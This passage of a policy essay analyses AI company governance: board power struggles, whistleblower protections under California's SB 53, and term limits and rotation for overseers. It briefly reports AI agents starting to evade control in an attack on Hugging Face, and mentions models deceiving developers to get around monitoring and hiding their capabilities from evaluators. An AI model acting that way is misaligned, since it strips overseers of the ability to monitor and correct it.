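The pause came before the resignations, so public criticism seems to have influenced it more than the members' departure did. The prospect of resignations may have helped if Smith knew they were coming. After resigning, the members had no further say in what Axon did. The company set up a new advisory council, whose members it also chose. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, the product the old board had persuaded the company not to sell. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on that board, criticised the company for going ahead without enough public debate.

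The technology may have improved enough to justify this. The old board had seven years of experience with the company and could have examined that claim, but its members had resigned, for a good reason.

### Alternatives, money and loyalty

In each of these cases, the formal rules were a poor guide to who would win. OpenAI's directors had the most formal power but lost within days. Axon's advisers had no formal power, yet they got the company to pause a project within a weekend.

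| Board | Who could manage without the other side | Who controlled the money | Where the staff stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Altman, who had an offer from Microsoft | Microsoft and the investors buying staff shares | With Altman |
| DeepMind's proposed independent structure | Google, which owned the company | Google | No public revolt over it |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Google | Google | Thousands against one of its members |
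| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Axon | Axon | No known revolt on either side |

None of the boards had a fallback. To keep Altman out, OpenAI's directors needed a successor whom the staff would follow and enough computing power to carry on without Microsoft's goodwill. They had neither on 17 November and couldn't arrange them by the 21st. Advisory boards can at least embarrass the company by resigning, but they can do so only once.

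The Safety and Security Committee is in a somewhat better position. Delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, so staff are less likely to revolt over it. If OpenAI ignored the committee, the attorneys general could take the company to court. The committee would be stronger still if it had its own lawyers and technical staff, and if it published its reasons so that employees knew why a model was delayed.

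Employees' financial stake in OpenAI remains a problem. The company's finance chief told them in August 2026 that it would be public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive the listing. Even if they do, the weeks before the listing will resemble November 2023, with thousands of employees waiting to find out what their shares are worth. If Kolter requests a third delay then, employees may object.

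## Whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 and other laws

OpenAI's safety committee can't request a delay over a danger it hasn't been told about, and Anthropic's trustees have the same problem. Both depend on employees who see the test results to pass on bad news, even when their managers would rather they didn't. Whistleblower laws are meant to make this safer by forbidding employers to punish people for giving certain information to certain recipients.

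California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at the most advanced AI companies, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. A company can't rewrite a statute the way Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause. But AI companies had a chance to influence the bill before it passed, and the final version protects fewer people than the early drafts did.

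### Who may report what

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use to train models, so an employee may not know whether the law covers her employer. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. Anthropic, however, had described itself as one of the companies the bill would govern.

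The new protections are for a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
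- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

This list determines which employees are covered. A covered employee may report information even if none of these incidents has occurred, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals either a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules.

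A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

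Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not protect her if she goes to a journalist or posts on X, even when the danger is imminent. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes a member of Congress.

"Reasonable cause to believe" is a fairly generous standard. An employee keeps her protection even if she is honestly and reasonably mistaken, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone would have died.

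The law also forbids frontier developers to make or enforce any policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making these disclosures. An exit agreement like OpenAI's would break this rule if it stopped an evaluator from warning the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. The company could still try to stop her from criticising it in a newspaper.

### The internal channel and the remedies

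Large frontier developers must let covered employees report such dangers and breaches anonymously inside the company. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

This gives a board information that its chief executive might prefer to withhold. At OpenAI, the directors on the safety committee would have to see the reports. Anthropic's trustees aren't directors, so they would have to ask for the reports or hear about them from the directors they chose. Quarterly reports are also slow. If Dana reported a skipped pathogen test in early January, the directors might learn of it in late March, long after the model's release.

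An anonymous report may not stay anonymous. If only five people saw a test result, the company can guess who reported it, and LawAI notes that nothing in SB 53 expressly bars the company from trying to find out. An employee may use the anonymous reporting channel if she acts in good faith, but she can sue over retaliation under SB 53 only if she also had reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could follow the procedure correctly, lose her anonymity, and have no retaliation claim under SB 53.

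If Dana had reasonable cause and the company fired her, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company would then lose unless it could prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. That is much harder than offering a plausible excuse, such as a reorganisation.

Dana could also ask a court for a temporary order before the trial, and the order would stay in force during an appeal. The judge would have to consider whether her treatment might frighten other employees into silence. An order that put her back in her job within weeks might do more for public safety than damages three years later, because she would see the next model's test results.

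It is less clear how much money a whistleblower could win. A court can make the company pay her lawyers. Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice* lists reinstatement and lost wages among the remedies under California's older whistleblower law. But in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) complains that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and predicts that this will lead to more litigation.

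The text doesn't specify how a court should treat lost equity. If the company fired Dana's deputy, Luis, for making a report, he would forfeit $3 million in unvested shares. He could argue that the loss was part of the retaliation, but he couldn't be sure of recovering it.

LawAI puts the official fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The employee's own lawsuit is a more serious threat to the company, if she can afford to wait for the outcome.

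### How it builds on the older law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protected employees in every industry. It covers any employee who tells a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate about what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law. But an AI company could skip a safety test and release a dangerous model without breaking any law, and an employee who reported this would have had little protection.

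Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group on AI policy had pointed out this gap, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 narrows it in two ways. Covered employees can now report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also created new legal duties for AI companies, and any employee can report a breach of them under the older law.

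SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

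### Four people who see the same hazard

Suppose Dana's company is a large frontier developer in San Francisco. The company promises in its published framework to run a pathogen test before every major release, and it states in its report on a new model that it ran the test. In fact it skipped the test, and four people have seen the model give a novice workable instructions for making a virus that could kill thousands.

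Dana evaluates such risks. Priya is an engineer who builds the chat interface. Tom is an outside contractor who tries to provoke dangerous answers from the model. Elena worked with Dana but left the company in the spring, shortly after seeing the instructions.

| Person | Warning the Attorney General about the danger | Reporting the false statement to the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, risk evaluator | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 and the older law |
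| Priya, product engineer | Probably not protected | Protected by the older law |
| Tom, contractor | Not protected, unless a court decides he is really a covered employee | Uncertain; it depends on how the company engages him |
| Elena, former evaluator | Uncertain if she first reports after leaving | Uncertain if she first reports after leaving |

Priya's position is better than the table suggests, because she can report the false statement and use the virus instructions as evidence of why it matters. She would be unwise to report only the danger. Some engineers may also count as covered employees. LawAI points out that anyone working on information security arguably addresses the risk of someone stealing the model's weights. A court could read the definition that broadly, or limit it to a few people on the safety team.

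Tom does almost the same work as Dana, but according to the Assembly committee's analysis, outside testers and auditors aren't protected. He might persuade a court that he is legally an employee, because California law generally presumes that workers are employees unless the company can show otherwise, for instance that their work falls outside its usual business. If a staffing agency supplied him, he could also argue that the company counts as his employer. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that "employer" in section 1102.5 includes a "client employer", roughly a business that uses another firm's workers. A self-employed consultant with her own testing company would struggle to make either argument.

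Elena's legal position depends on when she reports the danger. If she had reported it while employed and the company had then fired her, she could sue after leaving. But SB 53 defines a covered employee by her responsibilities at the company and doesn't mention former employees. If she reports for the first time in June, the company can't fire her, but it might sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement or try to cancel her shares. She could reply that SB 53 forbids the company to enforce a contract that stops evaluators from reporting, and that she signed hers as an evaluator. That argument is reasonable, but relying on it would be risky.

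SB 53 does not prevent Tom or Elena from speaking. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. A 2016 federal law also protects individuals from trade secret claims when they disclose secrets confidentially to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. But neither rule would stop the company from ending Tom's contract afterward.

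Insiders who want to resign in protest should therefore consider reporting first. An evaluator who follows Saunders's advice to leave when managers isolate her could lose her clearest legal protection if she has not yet contacted the Attorney General, though the advice may be sound in other respects. SB 53 would have done little for Coxon because he left first and then addressed the public.

### How the protections shrank

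Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the bill would have let employees, not only safety staff, report a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53.

SB 53 began with broad protections too. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the March 2025 draft, describes protections for employees generally. That draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. The final law is more generous to whistleblowers on this point because its threshold is lower. Early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet.

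Lawmakers narrowed the bill mostly between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before passing it. They removed contractors from the new protections and limited coverage to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. They also cut the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits.

The Public Press asked Wiener why he had made the changes, and he said he couldn't recall the details. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, before the vote, and his spokesman said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". The published records don't show who asked for which amendment.

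Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the Public Press that companies feared for their trade secrets, and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. This would be a strong argument against protecting leaks to newspapers, but it is weaker here because employees can report only to managers and officials, and the law exempts their reports from public records requests. If Tom told the Attorney General about the virus, the company's competitors wouldn't find out.

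The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group objected even to the narrower protections. They argued that existing law gave clear guidance because it covered illegal acts, whereas people could disagree about what counted as a substantial danger. They also wrongly claimed that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protected people who reported dangers to public health. Its whistleblower section covers fraud and breaches of securities rules.

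SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is hard to apply. Suppose an employee thinks a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. On average that is 100 deaths, but she can report it as a catastrophic risk only if a 1% chance is "material", and the law gives no figure. If she is certain that another model will kill 40 people, she can't report that as a catastrophic risk, because the toll of a single incident must exceed 50. For the same reason, she can't report a model that will kill 300 people in ten separate attacks of 30 deaths each.

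But this uncertainty mostly hurts employees. They may lose their jobs with no remedy if they misjudge the threshold, whereas a company risks a lawsuit. Lowering the threshold would help employees more than removing the protection, which is what the business groups wanted.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a foreseeable catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. The Public Press compares the law with aviation and rail law and goes too far in concluding that it protects employees only after harm has occurred. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but those categories determine which employees the law covers, not which risks they can report.

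The July attack on Hugging Face better illustrates the law's limits. OpenAI staff already knew of the agents' suspicious activity in late June. An OpenAI evaluator who wanted to warn the Attorney General then would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agents might cause 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. She could have made a case, because the agents were starting to evade control, but a cautious lawyer might have advised her to wait.

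SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Luskin objects that lawful government activity can be deadly, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which harmed people's health for decades. An OpenAI employee worried about the Pentagon's use of the company's models would need protection from another law. A federal statute protects defence contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to Congress or an inspector general, although it has exceptions for intelligence work.

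### Published promises

Supporters of SB 53 can fairly say that it protects employees who report problems other than catastrophic danger. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, point out that every employee is now protected when she reports that her company is misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risk. Before 2026, a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any AI law. Now a large frontier developer that ignores its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

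For example, OpenAI did not update its Preparedness Framework before it put GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level. If its promise to update it first was part of the framework it published under SB 53, an engineer with no safety duties could have reported the breach without estimating how many people the model might kill.

But a company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause, it published its new policy and its reasons, so an employee who reported the change probably could not have shown a breach. The penalty may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, since it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

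Ganz and Koch mainly object that the law puts too much of the burden on individuals. Companies must summarise their risk assessments, but they don't have to report a specific danger before it does harm. An evaluator who discovers such a danger may therefore be the only person able to tell the state, and she would risk her career by doing so.

She would also need to find someone there who understood her. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, surveyed staff at leading AI companies, and every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more worried than their colleagues, but a unanimous response is still a bad sign. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office planned to hire an AI expert. That would be a start, but checking Dana's warning about the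 virus would take a biologist and access to the model.

### New York, Illinois, Washington and Brussels

Other laws protect some of the people whom SB 53 leaves out.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Covered employees | Catastrophic risks, and breaches of SB 53 |
| General whistleblower law, New York | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial dangers to public health or safety |
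| General whistleblower law, Illinois | Employees | Breaches of law, and substantial dangers to public health or safety |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders, and breaches of securities rules |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US (proposed) | Employees, former employees and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities and violations |
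| Whistleblower Directive, EU | Workers, former workers and contractors, with protection for relatives | Breaches of EU law in listed fields |

New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, originally had its own whistleblower section. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version in December 2025 that leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general law, according to the Public Press. This may be better for New York's AI workers. LawAI notes that the general law covers serious harm to even one person, so a New York evaluator could report a model that would kill 40 people. She would have to try telling her employer before going to the government, except in cases such as imminent danger.

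Illinois extended its general whistleblower law in January 2025 to employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Like New York's law, it doesn't require employees to foresee 50 casualties. California therefore sets an unusually high bar for protecting employees who report dangers that break no law, even though most of the leading American AI companies are based there.

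Republican Senator Chuck Grassley proposed the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Luskin favours it because it has no casualty threshold and would stop employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, which SB 53 permits. The Act would protect both Tom and Elena. As far as is known, Congress has not passed it.

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its staff can also report some safety problems as shareholder fraud. An employee could do this if the company told investors that it had run a safety test it had skipped, and the lie was important enough to affect its share price. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Sarbanes-Oxley can also protect the employees of a listed company's contractors. The law wasn't written to deal with dangerous viruses, but Tom might find it more useful than SB 53.

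In the EU, the AI Office opened a whistleblowing channel in late 2025. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which was due to cover breaches of the AI Act explicitly from August 2026, protects people who go public when there is an imminent danger. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might report to Europe if no American agency has the necessary expertise. They could, but the directive works through European countries' own laws, which probably wouldn't stop a San Francisco company from firing them. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports.

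SB 53 could be overridden. It doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue over state AI laws and threatening to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. The order can't overturn SB 53. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and neither is known to have happened.

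If Congress overrode only the transparency rules, employees would also lose some whistleblower protection. Section 1102.5 would survive, but it wouldn't protect Priya for reporting a broken safety promise if that promise no longer had legal force.

### Use since January 2026

No official figures exist yet on how often employees have used SB 53. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. The totals will cover only employee reports that the office has reviewed, so they won't include most of those made inside companies or to federal agencies. They also won't show whether the reports led to any action, such as a company fixing a dangerous model.

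Confidentiality also makes successes harder to see than failures. If Dana warns the Attorney General, an official calls the company and the company runs the missing test, outsiders are unlikely to hear about it, because neither Dana nor the company will want publicity. If the company fires her instead, she may sue, and a lawsuit usually creates a public record. Public cases could therefore make the law look worse than it is, although private arbitration would hide some failures too.

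The best evidence that SB 53 works would be a company that wanted to punish a covered employee but backed down because of the law, though this would be very hard to detect. The next best evidence would be a contested retaliation case. The whistleblower protections should be considered untested until a court decides such a case or the Attorney General's figures provide useful evidence.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

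Research on fraud gives some idea of what to expect. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits and removed those that looked frivolous.

Of the frauds that came out through someone other than the company itself, employees exposed about 17%, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator, about 7%. Employees therefore exposed more frauds than either auditors or the SEC, even though many of them had no official duty to find fraud. This counts against limiting protection to staff with safety titles, since other employees at an AI company might notice something the safety team had missed.

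Reporting often hurt the employees' careers. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. The number of cases was small. Employees whose companies treated them well may also have been less likely to become publicly known, so the figure probably overstates the risk for someone who reports quietly. It is still a fairly good guide to what employees can expect once they are publicly named.

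Rewards seem to encourage insiders to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an insider can sue a company for defrauding the US government and usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The law matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds they studied, compared with 14% in other industries. They saw no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous suits. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

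Rewards may also deter fraud. Since 2011, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies that already faced similar state laws. They estimated that the SEC's programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

Some evidence, however, suggests that small rewards can discourage reporting. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) gave about 2,000 employees descriptions of misconduct at work and varied what the law offered for reporting it. When the misconduct seemed morally outrageous, a small reward could make people less willing to report than no reward, perhaps because the reward made a moral duty feel like a poorly paid job. Many AI safety staff regard their work as a moral duty, so a token payment might insult them.

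SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and copying the False Claims Act's reward wouldn't help much at SB 53's current penalties. If Luis received 30% of the $1 million maximum for one violation, he would get $300,000, a tenth of the value of the unvested shares he could lose. A $10 million penalty, the maximum before lawmakers cut it in September 2025, would pay him $3 million, so he would break even only if he were certain to win.

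Rewards for reporting fraud also depend on recovering money, whereas a successful safety warning may prevent any loss. California could instead pay a fixed sum, large enough to replace several years' income, whenever the Attorney General confirmed that a report had revealed a serious danger. Officials would then have to estimate the likelihood of a disaster that never happened, and the company would have a strong incentive to argue that it had been impossible.

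## Term limits, rotation and cooling-off periods

A law like SB 53 helps an insider who still wants to warn somebody, but it doesn't address the evaluator who has worked at the company for eight years, likes everyone there, and no longer sees much to warn about. Term limits are meant to replace her before she reaches that point, and cooling-off periods, which restrict where she can work next, are meant to stop her from trying to please a future employer.

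Someone serving a one-year term may well be less independent than someone serving a ten-year term, even though the shorter term sounds stricter.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | What it does for independence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short renewable term | One year as an Anthropic trustee | Removes a captured or lazy member quickly | The holder has to please whoever decides on renewal |
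| Single long term | Eight years on the European Central Bank's executive board | Nobody can offer or withhold another term | A bad appointee stays for years |
| Cap on total service | Two elected terms for a US president | Breaks up long friendships and habits | The holder still wants renewal until the last permitted term |
| Cooling-off period | A year in which senior US officials may not lobby their old agency | Makes the post harder to cash in on | Doesn't touch loyalty to current colleagues |

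Suppose Dana's company gives her a one-year contract as head of testing, and the chief executive decides each December whether to renew it. In November she finds that a new model can explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Even if nobody threatens her, she knows that reporting the finding could put her renewal at risk. If she had a single five-year term and the company could dismiss her only for misconduct, the chief executive would have no renewal to withhold. He could still leave her out of meetings, and she might still want a good reference when her term ended.

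Organisations can combine these limits. Italy long required listed companies to change their audit firm after nine years. Each appointment lasted three years, and the client could renew it twice. The prospect of renewal gave auditors a reason to keep the client happy in their first two terms, but not in their third. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta used this rule in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016) to test whether the hope of reappointment makes auditors lenient. They estimated how far companies had used accounting judgement to make their profits look better, and found that the accounts were more conservative in the auditors' final term.

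That fits the theory well, though it isn't conclusive. An auditor in her eighth year also knows the client better than she did in her second, so she may catch more. And auditors are paid by the companies they audit, which puts more pressure on their independence than most trustees or directors face.

Central banks use single long terms for much the same reason. A government facing an election tends to want low interest rates, so it would be risky to let it decide every few years whether the people who set them keep their jobs. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve up to fourteen years and can't be reappointed after a full term. The Fed chair, however, has a renewable four-year term. Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, needed President Obama's nomination and a Senate vote to remain chair in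 2010.

Officials with long legal terms don't always serve them in full. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti compared central banks in 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was more closely linked to how often the governor changed. Argentina's governors had a legal term of four years but stayed about one year on average. A single long term therefore needs a rule against early dismissal and somebody willing to enforce it.

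### One year at a time on the Trust

Anthropic's trustees face re-election by their fellow trustees each year, the kind of term that looks weakest on paper. Morley and colleagues, who designed the arrangement, wanted trustees to re-evaluate one another often, and compare the way trustees choose their successors to the way nonprofit hospital boards choose theirs.

Reappointment by fellow trustees is much better than reappointment by management, because a trustee who annoys Dario Amodei doesn't need his vote to stay. But it isn't clear from the published descriptions whether the trustees' duty to consult him about appointments also covers re-elections. If it does, he can comment on every trustee every year.

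Colleagues can also punish dissent. Suppose a trustee who often argues against the others has a 90% chance of re-election each year. She must win four re-elections to serve five years, so she has about a one in three chance of losing her seat early, even though her colleagues are quite tolerant in any given year. She may notice this risk and argue less.

The fee also gives trustees a reason to want another year, though a smaller one. Anthropic says trustees are "compensated only for their time and service", but the amount would matter more to some than to others. A former Federal Reserve chair presumably doesn't need it, and the prestige may matter more than the fee.

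Renewal seems to have been normal. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson served from 2023 to January 2026, so if the one-year rule applied throughout, their colleagues had re-elected them twice. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, must have won at least three re-elections. Anthropic announced that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", a phrase that would cover a trustee who wanted to go, one whose colleagues wanted her to go, and one who had become a nuisance to management. If a trustee were removed in the middle of a five-year term, people would at least ask why.

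It is unclear whether the listing changed any of this. The one-year term comes from Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust, which mentions no cap on total service. The opening pages of the October 2026 prospectus describe the trustees and their powers but give no term or cap. The Reuters account of the filing, carried by KSL, gives terms only for directors. According to Reuters, most large US companies have moved away from staggered boards like the one Anthropic plans and now elect every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. Shortly before the filing, loops pointed out that the trust agreement could contain further rules on choosing trustees that outsiders haven't seen.

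A better design would give each of the five trustees a single five-year term, with one term ending each year. No trustee would need anyone's approval to stay, and the chief executive would have a say over one seat a year instead of five. A foolish trustee might last until her term ran out, so four trustees could have the power to remove the fifth if they published their reasons. Five years is a long time in AI, and Anthropic might reasonably prefer three-year terms.

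Term length matters partly because the founders have no fixed term. If Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs each leave after two or three years, the founders will deal with new trustees for most of the decade, and those trustees will have to ask the founders how things work.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

The length of a director's service may matter less than whether she joined before or after the person she supervises. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen called a director "co-opted" if she had joined the board after the chief executive took office, because they assumed he would have influenced her appointment. In their data on large US companies from 1996 to 2010, a little under half of the directors were co-opted on average.

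As the share of co-opted directors rose, boards became less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. They also paid him more, without tying the pay more closely to results. Coles and his colleagues found that the number of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive predicted how well a board monitored him better than the total number of independent directors did. Directors with no business ties to the company tended to behave like insiders if they owed their seats to him.

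This is a correlation, and causation may partly run the other way. A board has less reason to dismiss a successful chief executive, so he stays longer and more directors join during his tenure. The researchers controlled for performance and other differences, but they could not assign directors to companies at random.

OpenAI and Anthropic both do badly by this measure. In early September 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit board had ten members, and Adam D'Angelo was the only outside director who had joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019. Anthropic has no outside directors who joined before its chief executive took over, because Amodei has held the job since the company began.

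The comparison is rather unfair to Anthropic, since any company still run by its founder will score badly. The measure also doesn't account for who picked a director. Hastings and Narasimhan joined under Amodei, but the Trust chose them, so he can influence their selection only by commenting on who becomes a trustee. Whether that separation is enough depends on how much weight the trustees give his comments, and the trustees don't publish those discussions.

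Evidence on length of service is less consistent. In *Zombie Board* (2018), Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary found that company performance improved as outside directors' average tenure rose to roughly a decade, then declined. To check whether tenure was causing this, they looked at outside directors who had died suddenly, because a sudden death has nothing to do with the company's plans. Share prices tended to rise when a death moved the board's average tenure closer to the best length, and fall when it moved the average further away.

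Ying Dou, Sidharth Sahgal and Emma Jincheng Zhang reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?* (2015). They found that independent directors with at least 15 years on the board attended more meetings, and that companies with more of these directors paid the chief executive less and were more likely to dismiss him for poor performance.

Long service may be good in directors who were independent to begin with, which would reconcile these findings. A simple cap treats a director who has outlasted three chief executives, and may be hard to impress, the same as one who joined under the present chief executive and has served beside him for 15 years. The UK's corporate governance code takes a middle course, under which a company that still wants to call a director independent after nine years should explain why. None of Anthropic's outside directors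 has served for even four years, so a nine-year rule would make no difference there until the 2030s.

### Rotating the people who do the checking

Rotation moves people between posts on a schedule, so that nobody supervises the same colleagues or clients for too long. The best evidence on rotation comes from auditing, because regulators have debated it there for decades. The European Union requires most listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, though some can get extensions. The United States requires only that the audit firm change the partner in charge every five years.

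A company that replaces its whole audit firm loses that firm's knowledge of its business. Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio studied Italy's nine-year rule in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015). They found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of firm, and that the outgoing firm charged about 7% more than normal in its last year. So the strictness that the other Italian study found in auditors' final terms may come partly from experience, which the client loses when the firm leaves.

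Changing only the audit partner seems to cost less. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang used unusual data on the corrections that Chinese auditors made to companies' accounts before publication. Auditors made more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. Departing partners probably made more corrections because they knew someone else would soon read their files.

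Rotation could help keep outside evaluators at AI companies independent. Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the company to do this whether or not its competitors agree to slow down. An evaluator with a desk at the company will see far more than one who receives a finished model for two weeks, but she'll also eat lunch with the people whose work she checks. Very few organisations can test advanced models for dangerous abilities, so banning one of them from Anthropic after a few years would be wasteful. The same organisation could send a different person every 18 months, with a month's overlap, and have each new evaluator repeat one of her predecessor's tests from scratch.

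Rotation wouldn't suit every job. It's hard to replace someone who has spent three years learning to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do, and her handover notes may leave out the most useful part of what she knows.

### Between companies and governments

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, often before release and with the companies' cooperation. They need people who understand those models, and most such people work or have worked for the companies.

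| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | Chief scientist of the UK institute |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI's governance team | Chief technology officer of the UK institute |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US institute, under its earlier name | Anthropic, in 2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister, who set up the UK institute in 2023 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, in October 2025 |
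| Paul Nakasone | Head of the National Security Agency until February 2024 | OpenAI's board, in June 2024 |

Many people in AI safety would trust Paul Christiano in any of his posts. But he has helped supervise both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in between he worked for the US institute that tests their models.

US law restricts what former officials do more than where they work. Under 18 U.S.C. 207, they may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also can't lobby their former agency for a year. Neither rule stops an official from joining a company she used to test, or from telling its lobbyists whom to call. Nakasone could therefore join OpenAI's board four months after leaving office, although another law barred him, as a former four-star general, from lobbying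 the Pentagon for two years. President Biden's appointees signed a stricter pledge, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

For up to two years after leaving government, British civil servants need permission to take some jobs. An evaluator who had official dealings with a company would normally have to ask before joining it. The committee that advised on the most senior cases told Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, not to lobby the government for his new employers until two years after he left office. Sunak said he would give his pay from those jobs to charity. The committee could not fine anyone who ignored its advice. The government abolished it that same month and divided its work between two other bodies.

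Neither country's rules apply to a move like Cuéllar's, from Anthropic's Trust to its management. A one-year wait would have kept him out of management until August 2027. It would also have made the job offer useless as a reward for being an agreeable trustee, whether or not anyone meant it as one. Anthropic could write such a rule in one paragraph, though it might object that the rule would make empty seats on the Trust even harder to fill.

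### Research on the revolving door

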